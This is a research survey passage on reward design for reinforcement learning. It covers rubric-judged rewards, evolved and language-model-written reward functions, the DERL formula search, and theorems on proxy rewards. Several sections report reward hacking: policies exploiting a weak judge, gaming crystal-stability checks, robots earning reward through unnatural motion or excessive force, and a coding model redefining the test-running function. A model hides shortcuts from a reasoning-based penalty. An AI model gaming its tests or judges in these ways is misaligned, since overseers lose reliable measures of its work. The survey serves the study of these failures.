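Unlike PAPO, *FLARE* (2026) provides judged feedback even when every answer is wrong. It applies to agents that fix software bugs over dozens of steps. A 4-billion-parameter judge labels each completed step as safe, a trivial risk or a critical risk, and names the type of error. The judge's training data came from tracing failed attempts to their causes and from inserting errors into successful ones.

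The method converts the labels into numbers using how often attempts succeeded when restarted from similar steps. Later steps count for more, so in a 50-step attempt the first step has about a fifth of the weight of the last. The penalty for an error is multiplied by 2 the second time that type of error occurs and by 4 the third. The reward is the average step score, plus 1 if the final fix passes the tests. Because the scores are averaged, an agent can't earn more just by adding steps of the same quality.

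With this reward, the average pass rate on four coding benchmarks was 41.2%, compared with 37.8% for training on test results alone. Gains on individual benchmarks ranged from 2.7 to 4.5 points. All other training settings were the same, but the figures don't include a measure of variation between runs.

The step scores also correlated with success before they were used as a reward. In pairs of one passing and one failing attempt, the passing attempt had the higher average score 76% of the time. This is good evidence that judged scores can help on long tasks, even though GRPO can't credit individual steps when their scores are averaged into one reward.

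### Exploiting the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's progress comes from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models then graded the same responses using the same rubrics. Every 25 updates, the researchers calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three graders rejected.

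With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the criteria the policy was learning to satisfy were met only according to this weak judge's scores. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

Both judges made the same kinds of error, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In about a third of these errors, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example. In another third, it credited something that the response had implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic.

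These results are also relevant to the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, which used GPT-4o-mini as their judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that with this judge, performance on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, performance kept improving until the end of training.

### Exploiting the rubric

A better judge can't apply a criterion that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues also used the three strong models to compare responses from before and after training in medicine with GPT-OSS-120B. The trained model's response won on 86% of questions when the judges used the rubric, but the original model's response won on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

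The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, responses went from meeting 28% of the inclusion criteria to meeting 43%, but they met a slightly smaller share of the others. HealthBench also puts most of its weight (76%) on inclusion, so a higher HealthBench score doesn't show that the responses were better overall.

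Judges without a rubric aren't ground truth either, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. But the judges preferred the original model in all four runs. Training with the stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### Testing the safeguards

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested leaving out a random part of every rubric at each training step, a safeguard that takes less compute than a stronger judge. The judge scores all responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is kept, while a response that is better in many ways still tends to score well.

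GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and a stronger model graded the trained models on different questions. The table shows the stronger model's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

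Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Training without dropout and stopping near the peak would have been better than training with dropout to step 600.

Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most did even worse, averaging 27.0. DR Tulu selects its added criteria on a similar principle, but it also writes new ones to address the faults it finds, which may offset the risk. Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, and dropping these together improved the results further, because any duplicate left in would keep rewarding the same shortcut.

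Knowing when to stop training normally requires a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much per token in this study. Mahmoud and colleagues replace the judge with a measurement of the policy itself. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap narrows while the policy learns to do what the rubric describes. In all four of their runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three strong graders gave their highest scores.

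Other work tries to catch reward hacking earlier. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge so that they can tell when a policy starts to exploit them. They use an agent to look for that point in the training logs. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts.

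There is less evidence for a veto, which cancels the whole reward when one criterion fails. The closest test is the product in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where a wrong answer cancelled the judged score. It prevented the collapse but added only 0.4 points of accuracy, and in that case a program could check the answer. In the bicarbonate example, a veto on the safe-dose criterion would reduce the risky answer's score from 0.38 to 0, but only if the judge noticed the wrong dose. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria it judged, even before the policy began to exploit its mistakes.

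## Learning the composition automatically

Designers wrote most of these composition rules by hand, or had a language model write them once. They could instead try many rules, train a policy with each and keep the rule whose policy does best. Such a search looks for

R* = argmax over R of F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that training produces with reward R, and F is the score that this policy gets on the task. Each candidate costs a training run, so the search has to find a good reward in few tries.

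### Evolving a reward

The best reward for training doesn't have to resemble the score F. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) showed this with a simulated animal in a 6 × 6 grid that has food in one corner and water in another. The animal's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to the score, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty.

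They tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives a number for every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gives −0.05 when the animal is hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it is only hungry. This difference of 0.04 encourages drinking, and agents trained with it scored higher than agents rewarded only for eating. Much larger or smaller penalties for thirst worked less well. The same function gives 1.0 when the animal is fed but thirsty and only 0.5 when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, which looks like a mistake but probably matters little because the animal is so rarely fed.

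Testing every function is practical only for a small set. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) instead searches with a population of programs, repeatedly altering and recombining the best ones. The paper suggests that this method is most useful when environments vary or change over time, or when the agent has little time to learn. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), a shorter paper on the same grid, found that evolved rewards beat the best of the 3,240 functions. The search also soon learned to ignore extra inputs that contained random numbers.

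In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) evolved reward functions as trees of simple operations on the agent's observations. The environment gave the learner only a total reward at the end of each episode, while the trees gave feedback at every step. On four simulated robots, policies trained only on the trees' rewards did poorly. Combining these policies with directly evolved ones worked better than evolution alone on three of the four robots.

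For a helicopter game, the method found a reward with 22 operations, compared with 5,634 parameters in a neural-network alternative. It can be written as a short Python function, but Sheikh and colleagues don't claim that people can interpret it.

### Language models that write reward code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used a language model, GPT-4, to propose the changes. GPT-4 read a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, then wrote 16 reward functions in Python. The researchers trained a policy with each. They then gave GPT-4 the code of the best reward function and a summary of how the value of each term had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 new versions. They ran five rounds per search and five searches per task. The resulting rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks. Without the summaries of individual terms, the average score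 across nine of these tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's model receives only numbers as feedback. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds video. Its agent, RDA, uses a vision-language model to split the instruction into subtasks. The model scores each trained policy on every subtask from recordings, describes what went wrong, and then revises both the subtasks and the reward code.

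In one task, a humanoid robot has to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package. An early RDA policy pushed it with the robot's torso, so the model multiplied the reward for moving the package by

min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

This is a gate that pays for forward movement only while both hands touch the package. Success had reached 100% early in the search, but the policy's alignment score was only 0.30. By the last round it was 0.68. (Another model, GPT-4.1, rated from videos how well the behaviour matched the instruction.)

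On 12 tabletop tasks, RDA scored 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for success, slightly above Eureka's 0.87 for both. Expert-written dense rewards scored 0.68 and 0.74. On four humanoid tasks, RDA had a larger lead in alignment (0.70 against Eureka's 0.47), but its success rate of 0.42 was slightly lower than Eureka's. Lee and colleagues therefore present better alignment, rather than higher success, as their main contribution. One OpenAI model guided the search and another measured alignment, so the two may miss some of the same problems.

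*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods on up to 21 robot tasks, with the same training algorithm and mostly the same amount of training. REvolve, which evolves several separate groups of rewards, performed best overall. RDA beat REvolve on the humanoid tasks, but RDA's results were less consistent there and on assistive-care tasks. The paper also tests 30 design choices separately, of which only four clearly helped.

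Individual proposals vary a great deal. In one round of Eureka from that comparison, a model wrote eight reward functions for a button-pressing task, and the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar spread among 50 reward functions for language-model reasoning. Most led to F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.65, six led to scores above 0.75, and the worst led to a score of 0.059.

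### A proposer that trains on the results

The models in Eureka and RDA can read some earlier results, but their weights never change. Cheng and colleagues, who wrote the general form R = Func(g₁, …, gₖ), train the proposer as well as the policy in their method, Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning (DERL).

For ALFWorld, the household simulator, it has four primitives:

- g₁: 1 if the agent completed the task, otherwise 0
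- g₂: the average step score over the first third of the attempt
- g₃: the same for the middle third
- g₄: the same for the last third

The step scores come from an earlier method called RLVMR. The policy labels each action, for example as exploration or planning, and a simple text-matching rule checks whether the action fits its label.

The proposer is a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. It can write only the names of existing primitives, numbers, parentheses and the operators for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. With these it can write many formulas, including the outcome reward and the plain average. A formula that won't run, for instance because its parentheses don't match, scores 0.

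One step of the search works as follows:

1. The proposer writes eight formulas.
2. For each formula, a separate copy of the policy trains with GRPO on 80% of the training tasks.
3. Each trained policy attempts the other 20%, called the validation tasks.
4. The success rate on the validation tasks becomes the formula's reward, and GRPO updates the proposer.

There are therefore two objectives. Let φ be a formula, θ the policy's weights, o an attempt and ψ the proposer's weights. The policy maximizes its expected reward under the formula:

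J_in(θ) = E[R_φ(o)]

The proposer maximizes the expected validation success of the policies that its formulas produce:

J_out(ψ) = E[v(φ)]

Here v(φ) is the success rate of the policy trained with φ. The gradient of the second objective is

∇J_out(ψ) = E[v(φ) · ∇ log π_ψ(φ)]

where π_ψ(φ) is the probability that the proposer writes φ. Following this gradient makes formulas with successful policies more likely. It requires only the success rates, so nobody has to differentiate through the policy's training. In practice, Cheng and colleagues replace v with the formula's GRPO advantage within each group of eight.

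In one ALFWorld search, the first eight formulas scored 0, 0, 0, 0.023, 0.850, 0.879, 0.885 and 0.895. The best formula gets an advantage of +1.04, the one that scored 0.850 gets +0.94, and each formula that scored 0 gets −1.01. This update mainly teaches the proposer to avoid formulas that fail.

By the fourth step, all eight scores were between 0.824 and 0.898, and the proposer had written the same formula three times. The three policies trained with it scored 0.875, 0.879 and 0.893, which gave the same formula advantages of roughly +0.3, +0.5 and +1.1. The later updates therefore depend partly on chance.

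The method has two versions. DERL-base starts every policy from the same model and keeps the best formula from the last step. DERL-full divides a single training run into rounds, each starting from the best policy of the previous one, so the search finds a sequence of formulas suited to different stages of learning. Both versions end by training a new policy on all the training tasks with the formula or formulas found.

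### A formula from the search

One of the formulas that DERL found for agents is

R = g₁ + g₂ · g₃/2 − g₄/3

Suppose a successful attempt has six steps with scores of 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The averages for the three thirds are 0.5, 1 and 0, so the reward is 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 − 0 = 1.25. The table compares this attempt with the extreme cases.

| Attempt | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six-step example | 1, 0.5, 1, 0 | 1.25 |
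| Lowest-scoring success | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.67 |
| Highest-scoring failure | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| Lowest-scoring failure | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.33 |

Every success scores higher than every failure, but failures still differ from one another, so a group with no success can provide a training signal. As with other sums, a policy that succeeds more often can still earn a lower average reward. A policy that always fails, with perfect early and middle steps and a last-third score of 0, averages 0.50, while one that succeeds 40% of the time with step scores of 0 throughout averages 0.40.

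The formula treats the three parts of an attempt differently, but it produces one number at the end, so basic GRPO still gives the same credit to a good start and a poor finish.

### Results on agent tasks

Cheng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulator of elementary-school experiments. The baselines include GiGPO, which adds step-level credit assignment to GRPO, and RLVMR, which uses the step scores in a hand-designed reward. The table shows success rates, averaged over four seeds for the methods that Cheng and colleagues trained themselves. "Familiar" tests use the same types of task and object as training, "new objects" tests change the objects, and "new tasks" tests use task types the policy never trained on.

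| Test | Outcome reward | Average of primitives | GiGPO | RLVMR | DERL-base | DERL-full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: familiar | 76.6% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 89.1% | 91.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld: new objects | 71.1% | 85.4% | 83.2% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 88.3% |
| ALFWorld: new tasks | 29.7% | 30.5% | 48.0% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 76.4% |
| ScienceWorld: familiar | 21.1% | 37.9% | 25.8% | 46.9% | 47.7% | 98.2% |
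| ScienceWorld: new objects or settings | 13.7% | 31.3% | 15.2% | 34.4% | 43.0% | 95.3% |
| ScienceWorld: new tasks | 10.9% | 18.0% | 4.7% | 26.5% | 30.1% | 31.3% |

On familiar ALFWorld tasks, most of the improvement over the outcome reward comes from simply adding the primitives. The average scores 11.5 points higher than the outcome reward, and DERL-base scores 2.9 points higher than the average. The 95% confidence intervals for the average and DERL-base overlap on these tasks, on ALFWorld tasks with new objects, and on familiar ScienceWorld tasks.

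On new types of ALFWorld task, the average is barely better than the outcome reward, while DERL-base more than doubles the outcome reward's success rate. The intervals are far apart (26% to 35% for the average and 61% to 69% for DERL-base). This is the strongest result for learning the formula. However, the intervals seem to cover only repeats of the final training, so they don't measure how much the result would change with a second search.

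DERL-full scored 98.2% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, about twice DERL-base's score. In the first round of the search, it looked the same as training on the plain average, and it did better only in the second and third rounds. Cheng and colleagues attribute this later improvement to rewards that suit the policy's current abilities. Devidze and colleagues tested adaptive rewards based on the same idea in small navigation tasks. But on new types of task, DERL-full scored only about one point higher than DERL-base.

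### Results in mathematics

For mathematics, the four primitives check whether the answer is correct, whether it is in a box, whether the text contains markers such as "Step 1", and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds. MATH is the harder of the two test sets.

| Reward | Trained on MATH: MATH | Trained on both: MATH | Trained on both: GSM8K |
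|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 59.1 | 58.8 | 82.6 |
| Outcome and format | 56.8 | 55.9 | 86.4 |
| Average of primitives | 54.9 | 55.8 | 86.5 |
| DERL-base | 60.5 | 60.2 | 87.0 |
| DERL-full | 60.9 | 60.2 | 87.6 |

Averaging the primitives raises scores on GSM8K but lowers them on MATH by 3 to 4 points. The rewards found by the search raise scores on both, though the gain on MATH is less than 2 points and Cheng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results.

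One formula that the search found is g₁ + 0.5g₂ + 0.1(g₃ + g₄), a weighting that a careful designer might have tried without the search. With this formula, a wrong answer that is in a box and has step markers earns 0.6 out of 1.7, or about a third of the maximum reward, compared with half when the reward is the average.

### Whether the proposer has to learn

A search that trains dozens of policies might find a good formula even if the proposer never improved. To test this, Cheng and colleagues compared three proposers on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Random search sampled formulas from the untrained proposer. GPT-4o read the formulas and scores from the previous step and wrote new ones. DERL trained its small proposer as usual. Each search trained 56 policies, one for each of eight formulas in each of seven steps.

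| Proposer | Average accuracy, first step | Average accuracy, last step | Final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 76.1% | 74.8% | 76.5% |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 76.9% | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| DERL-base | 75.1% | 78.3% | 79.2% |

The outcome reward alone gave 75.8%. DERL started with the worst proposals and ended with the best, so training the proposer helped here. But GPT-4o is an old model, and it was given only one previous step.

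Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, keep the language model frozen but let it consult the full record of the search, including failed candidates. In a tree search over rewards that they examined, 77% of the 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. On two-handed robot tasks, their agent's success rate was 29.9% higher in relative terms than the average of existing methods. A frozen model that can consult the full record is therefore a stronger baseline than the one in Cheng and colleagues' test.

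Training the proposer can also raise the average quality of its proposals without improving the best one. In the ALFWorld search above, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.87 over four steps, while the best score rose only from 0.895 to 0.898. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise reports that training a model with GRPO to suggest improvements to training code raised its average reward but not its maximum. A designer needs only the best formula, so random search might have done nearly as well on ALFWorld. The comparison with equal computation didn't test this, because it covered only GSM8K.

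Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the search could recover from a bad primitive. They reversed the sign of the format check, so that a boxed answer scored −1. The proposer gave this primitive a negative weight, which restored its original meaning, and the final policy reached 77.8%. Removing any one auxiliary primitive gave results between 77.9% and 78.9%. All these results were above the 75.8% reached with the outcome reward.

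The search takes a lot of compute. DERL-base trained 128 policies for ALFWorld and 40 for ScienceWorld before the final run. Each ALFWorld policy trained for 40 epochs, for a total of 5,120 epochs, compared with 100 for the final policy. DERL-full needs much less compute because its rounds are short. Its ALFWorld search used 80 runs of 10 epochs, equivalent to eight full training runs. On GSM8K, writing four formulas per step instead of eight halved the compute and gave the same final accuracy.

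### Formulas that look wrong

The published list from the ALFWorld search includes two formulas that a designer would probably reject, shown in simplified form as A and B in the table. The table also includes the formula worked through above, the one that the proposer wrote three times in the fourth step, and formula C, which failed. A formula's validation score is the success rate of the policy trained with it.

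| Formula | Best failure | Worst success | Best success | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: g₁(g₂ + 2g₃/3) − 4g₂ + g₄ + 2 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 3.67 | 0.895 |
| B: g₁ + 0.2g₂ + 0.6g₃ − 5g₄ − 5 | −4.20 | −9.00 | −3.20 | 0.898 |
| C: g₁(g₂ + g₃g₄ − g₄) | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.023 |
| g₁ + g₂g₃/2 − g₄/3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.859, 0.898 |
| g₁ + 0.5g₂ + 0.25g₃ + 0.125g₄ + 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.94 | 0.875 to 0.893 |

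Formula A can give a failed attempt a reward of 3 and a successful one −1. In formula B, the penalty for good step scores in the last third can be five times the reward for success. Yet the policies trained with each formula completed about 90% of the validation tasks, as many as those trained with formulas that always rank success above failure.

A possible explanation is that the highest-scoring attempt under A and B is still a success. The step scores depend on how the policy labels its actions, so the policy can probably change these scores without changing what it does in the kitchen. Under B, the policy could first learn to label its late actions badly. Once every attempt in a group does this, the large penalty no longer affects the advantages, and success is worth more than the other two terms combined. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this.

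A reward formula can give its highest score to a successful attempt and still be hard to learn from. This happened with formula C, whose policy almost never completed a task. C gives every failure a score of 0, so a group of attempts with no success provides no learning signal. It can also score an early, clumsy success below a failure.

Small weights can be just as misleading, because GRPO's normalization can turn a reward difference of 0.0001 into a full-sized advantage in a group where every attempt fails. This can happen with another formula in the list, g₁ + 0.01 + 0.0001g₂ + 0.000001g₃ + 0.00000001g₄, even though it looks like an outcome reward. The policy trained with it scored 0.865.

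Reading a formula can still reveal some faults. In three of the listed formulas, success never raises the reward, and the policies trained on them scored 0, 0.002 and 0.010. Another formula appears to be half the sum of the four primitives, which is equivalent to the plain average under GRPO. It can give a failure a higher reward than a success, and its policy scored 0.779, the lowest of any formula that worked at all.

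Reading the better formulas, or training once with each, is not enough to pick the best one. The formula worked through above scored 0.859 in one step and 0.898 in another. It penalizes good step scores in the last third, while the formula that the proposer repeated rewards them. Their validation scores overlap, so these results don't show whether late steps deserve a penalty or a reward. The validation tasks are also of the same types as the training tasks, so A and B might do much worse on new types.

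Robot experiments also suggest that a good reward can look different from the one an expert would write. Ma and colleagues found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards they outperformed, and a few correlated negatively. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures the distance between generated rewards and the benchmarks' own rewards, ignoring differences due to potential-based shaping. This distance had almost no correlation with the trained policies' scores (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another).

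Cheng and colleagues recommend inspecting formulas before using them, and a line of arithmetic is easier to inspect than a neural network. Inspection would catch a formula that penalizes success. But rejecting every formula that could rank a failure above a success would have eliminated two of the best in this search.

### The search depends on the success check

Cheng and colleagues don't measure reward hacking. They report how often policies succeed, but not how the formula's reward changes alongside success during training, so a reader can't tell whether any policy gave up success to collect step scores. Choosing formulas by validation success should remove the worst cases, since a policy that collects step scores without finishing tasks has a low success rate.

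This protection depends on the quality of the success check. In DERL, the same check supplies g₁, rewards the proposer and measures the final result, so an error in it would affect all three. The check also measures only whether an attempt met the goal. In the Eureka experiments, GPT-4 used human comments to revise the reward for a running robot. The resulting robot ran more slowly and steadily, and 15 of 20 people preferred it to the faster one from the automatic search.

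There were more serious cases in the robot comparison. On the humanoid tasks of walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. Two simple hand-written programs, one that made the robot hop backwards and one that made it rock in place, earned about as much reward. In a care task, a policy from one of the searches scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

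## Wrong and missing primitives, and whether dense rewards are hacked more

A search over formulas can reverse the sign of a bad primitive or give it zero weight, but it can't change what the primitive measures or add a primitive that the designer left out. Designers who write the formula by hand face the same limit.

### Three kinds of error

A primitive is wrong if its score doesn't match what it is supposed to measure. The microwave check for the potato is wrong because it returns 1 for an egg. A primitive is missing if all the scores are accurate but none of them covers something the designer cares about, such as whether the potato is burnt. A sound test can also run on the wrong text, for example if the format check runs on the agent's reasoning instead of its commands.

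In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) found both a wrong primitive and a missing one in their reward. They used GRPO to train a model that generates crystal structures, hoping to find stable compounds that no database contains. Their stability primitive used a machine-learned model to estimate a structure's energy, then compared it with the energy of the most stable known combination of materials made from the same elements. The policy exploited successive versions of the reward.

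| How the reward treated stability | What the policy learned to generate |
|---|---|
| More reward the further a structure's energy fell below that of known materials | Lithium–oxygen structures whose energy the model badly underestimated |
| No extra reward below that level | Structures with few known competitors, which are easy to match |
| No update from structures with fewer than 12 known competitors | New packings of single elements |
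| The minimum reward for any single-element structure | Mostly compounds |

The first version contained a wrong primitive, since the lowest energy estimates came from errors in the model and not from stable materials.

The third version lacked a primitive that counted elements. One generated structure consisted only of magnesium atoms in an unusual packing. Its energy is close to that of ordinary magnesium, and no structure in the databases matches it, so a standard benchmark classifies it as a near-stable, novel material. The benchmark doesn't count elements either, so it doesn't distinguish a new packing of a known element from a new compound.

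The policy earned no rewards for these structures. They had too few known competitors, so training skipped them. Training did make below-average structures of other kinds less likely, so the policy drifted toward the skipped ones.

Before reinforcement learning, 13.4% of the model's structures were hits on the benchmark, meaning they counted as near-stable, unique and novel. Training without the single-element penalty raised the hit rate to 37.6%, but 53.5% of the hits were single elements, and excluding them left about 17.5%. Training with the penalty raised the hit rate to 45.5%, with single elements making up 0.4% of the hits. Plotting the benchmark score during training would not have exposed the problem, because the benchmark also counted single elements as hits.

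If a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts is based on a model's written reasoning instead of its actions, the model can learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

The theorem from Skalse and colleagues suggests that designers are unlikely to reach a proxy that no policy can exploit, even if they keep correcting errors one by one. The proof describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. The policy's expected return is then the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. Unless two reward functions weight the frequencies in equivalent ways, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other.

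Suppose the true reward is 1 for delivering the hot potato, and the proxy adds 0.1 for finding it. An agent finds the potato in 50% of attempts and delivers it in 20%. If it starts finding the potato in 70% of attempts but delivering it in only 19%, its proxy return rises from 0.25 to 0.26 while its true return falls from 0.20 to 0.19. Reducing the bonus to 0.01 wouldn't make the proxy safe, because the agent could still raise its proxy return by finding the potato more often and delivering it slightly less often.

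The theorem assumes a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain every small variation on at least one policy. Many natural restrictions on the set still meet this condition. For example, the result holds if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within some margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic policies.

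Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can follow only a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. If they do, any two nonconstant reward functions rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order.

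Even with a finite list, it can be hard to tell which proxies are safe. In the cleaning-robot example, suppose the proxy gives 1 for each room. It is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3.

Neither result settles the question for language models. A language model's policy can vary continuously, so the set of possible policies is infinite. But a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so this set need not include every small variation on any of its policies. Skalse and colleagues show that a safe proxy exists for some infinite sets that lack some of these variations, but not for others. They advise treating a learned reward as a way to produce a policy in a controlled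 setting, and validating that policy before deploying it.

A correct reward can also mislead if the agent trains in an inaccurate simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, on large sets of policies, if two simulators produce different rankings, they order some pair of policies in opposite ways, unless one simulator gives every policy the same value. With simulators, restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe approximation exists.

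### The cost of leaving something out

Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that a proxy can mislead, but not how much damage it can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the damage when a reward omits some of the attributes the designer values. In their example, a company wants its recommendation system to produce advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, but the reward covers only revenue and engagement. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100.

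Suppose the system starts with a lot of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is useful at first, because revenue and engagement start out low. After the midpoint, the loss in diversity and well-being from each further gain outweighs the benefit.

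The loss is limited here because the omitted attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. The theorem also assumes that the proxy reward stays fixed and is optimized until it can't go any higher. Under these conditions, a reward eventually fails whether it covers two of ten attributes or nine.

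This may help explain the results with the medical rubrics that mostly rewarded responses for including content. A response has limited space, and as training filled it with more content, conciseness and accuracy fell.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values while the agent improves the others, though this is difficult if the designer can't list them. The other is to change the reward as conditions change, so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react. The guards in the crystal project are an informal version of the second remedy, since its designers added each one after looking at what the policy was generating.

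### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

In some tasks, the designer knows exactly what counts as success but can't write it as a reward for individual steps. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a lamp, and should switch on exactly one of them. Let the reward in the first room be a for switching the lamp on and a′ for leaving it off, and let b and b′ be the same for the second room. Ignoring discounting,

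(a + b′) + (a′ + b) = (a + b) + (a′ + b′)

The left side is the total return of the two correct policies, and the right side is the total return of the two wrong ones. Since the totals are equal, the correct policies can't both score higher than the wrong ones, whatever the four rewards are.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give an abstract version of this example. They study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. These rewards also cannot express the task of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. Their results concern deterministic policies in finite environments.

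They also provide an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies, and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They tested it on random tasks in small environments. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the proportion of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both, so a reward that was right in one kitchen may have to change for another.

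The usual solution is to give the state a memory. If the state records whether the first lamp is on, the reward in the second room can depend on it, as in a reward machine. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that later work by Abel and colleagues resolved one of the original counterexamples by using a richer state. This is less of a problem for language models because their state normally includes all the text so far, and many of their primitives take the whole attempt as input. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines further limits for tasks that have several objectives, involve attitudes to risk, or are defined partly by what the agent could have done.

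### Paying for each test passed

Dense rewards might be easier to exploit, because every added primitive is another check an agent can satisfy without doing the task. But rewarding the process might also leave less room to cheat than a single check at the end.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) directly compared sparse and dense rewards in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where the model could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests. The sparse reward gave credit for correctness only if the program passed every test, while the dense reward gave credit in proportion to the number of tests passed. They used ten random seeds.

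Cheating first appeared at about the same time with both rewards. It became widespread slightly later with the dense reward, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. By the end of training, the cheating rates were almost equal, and the models trained with the dense reward solved slightly more problems.

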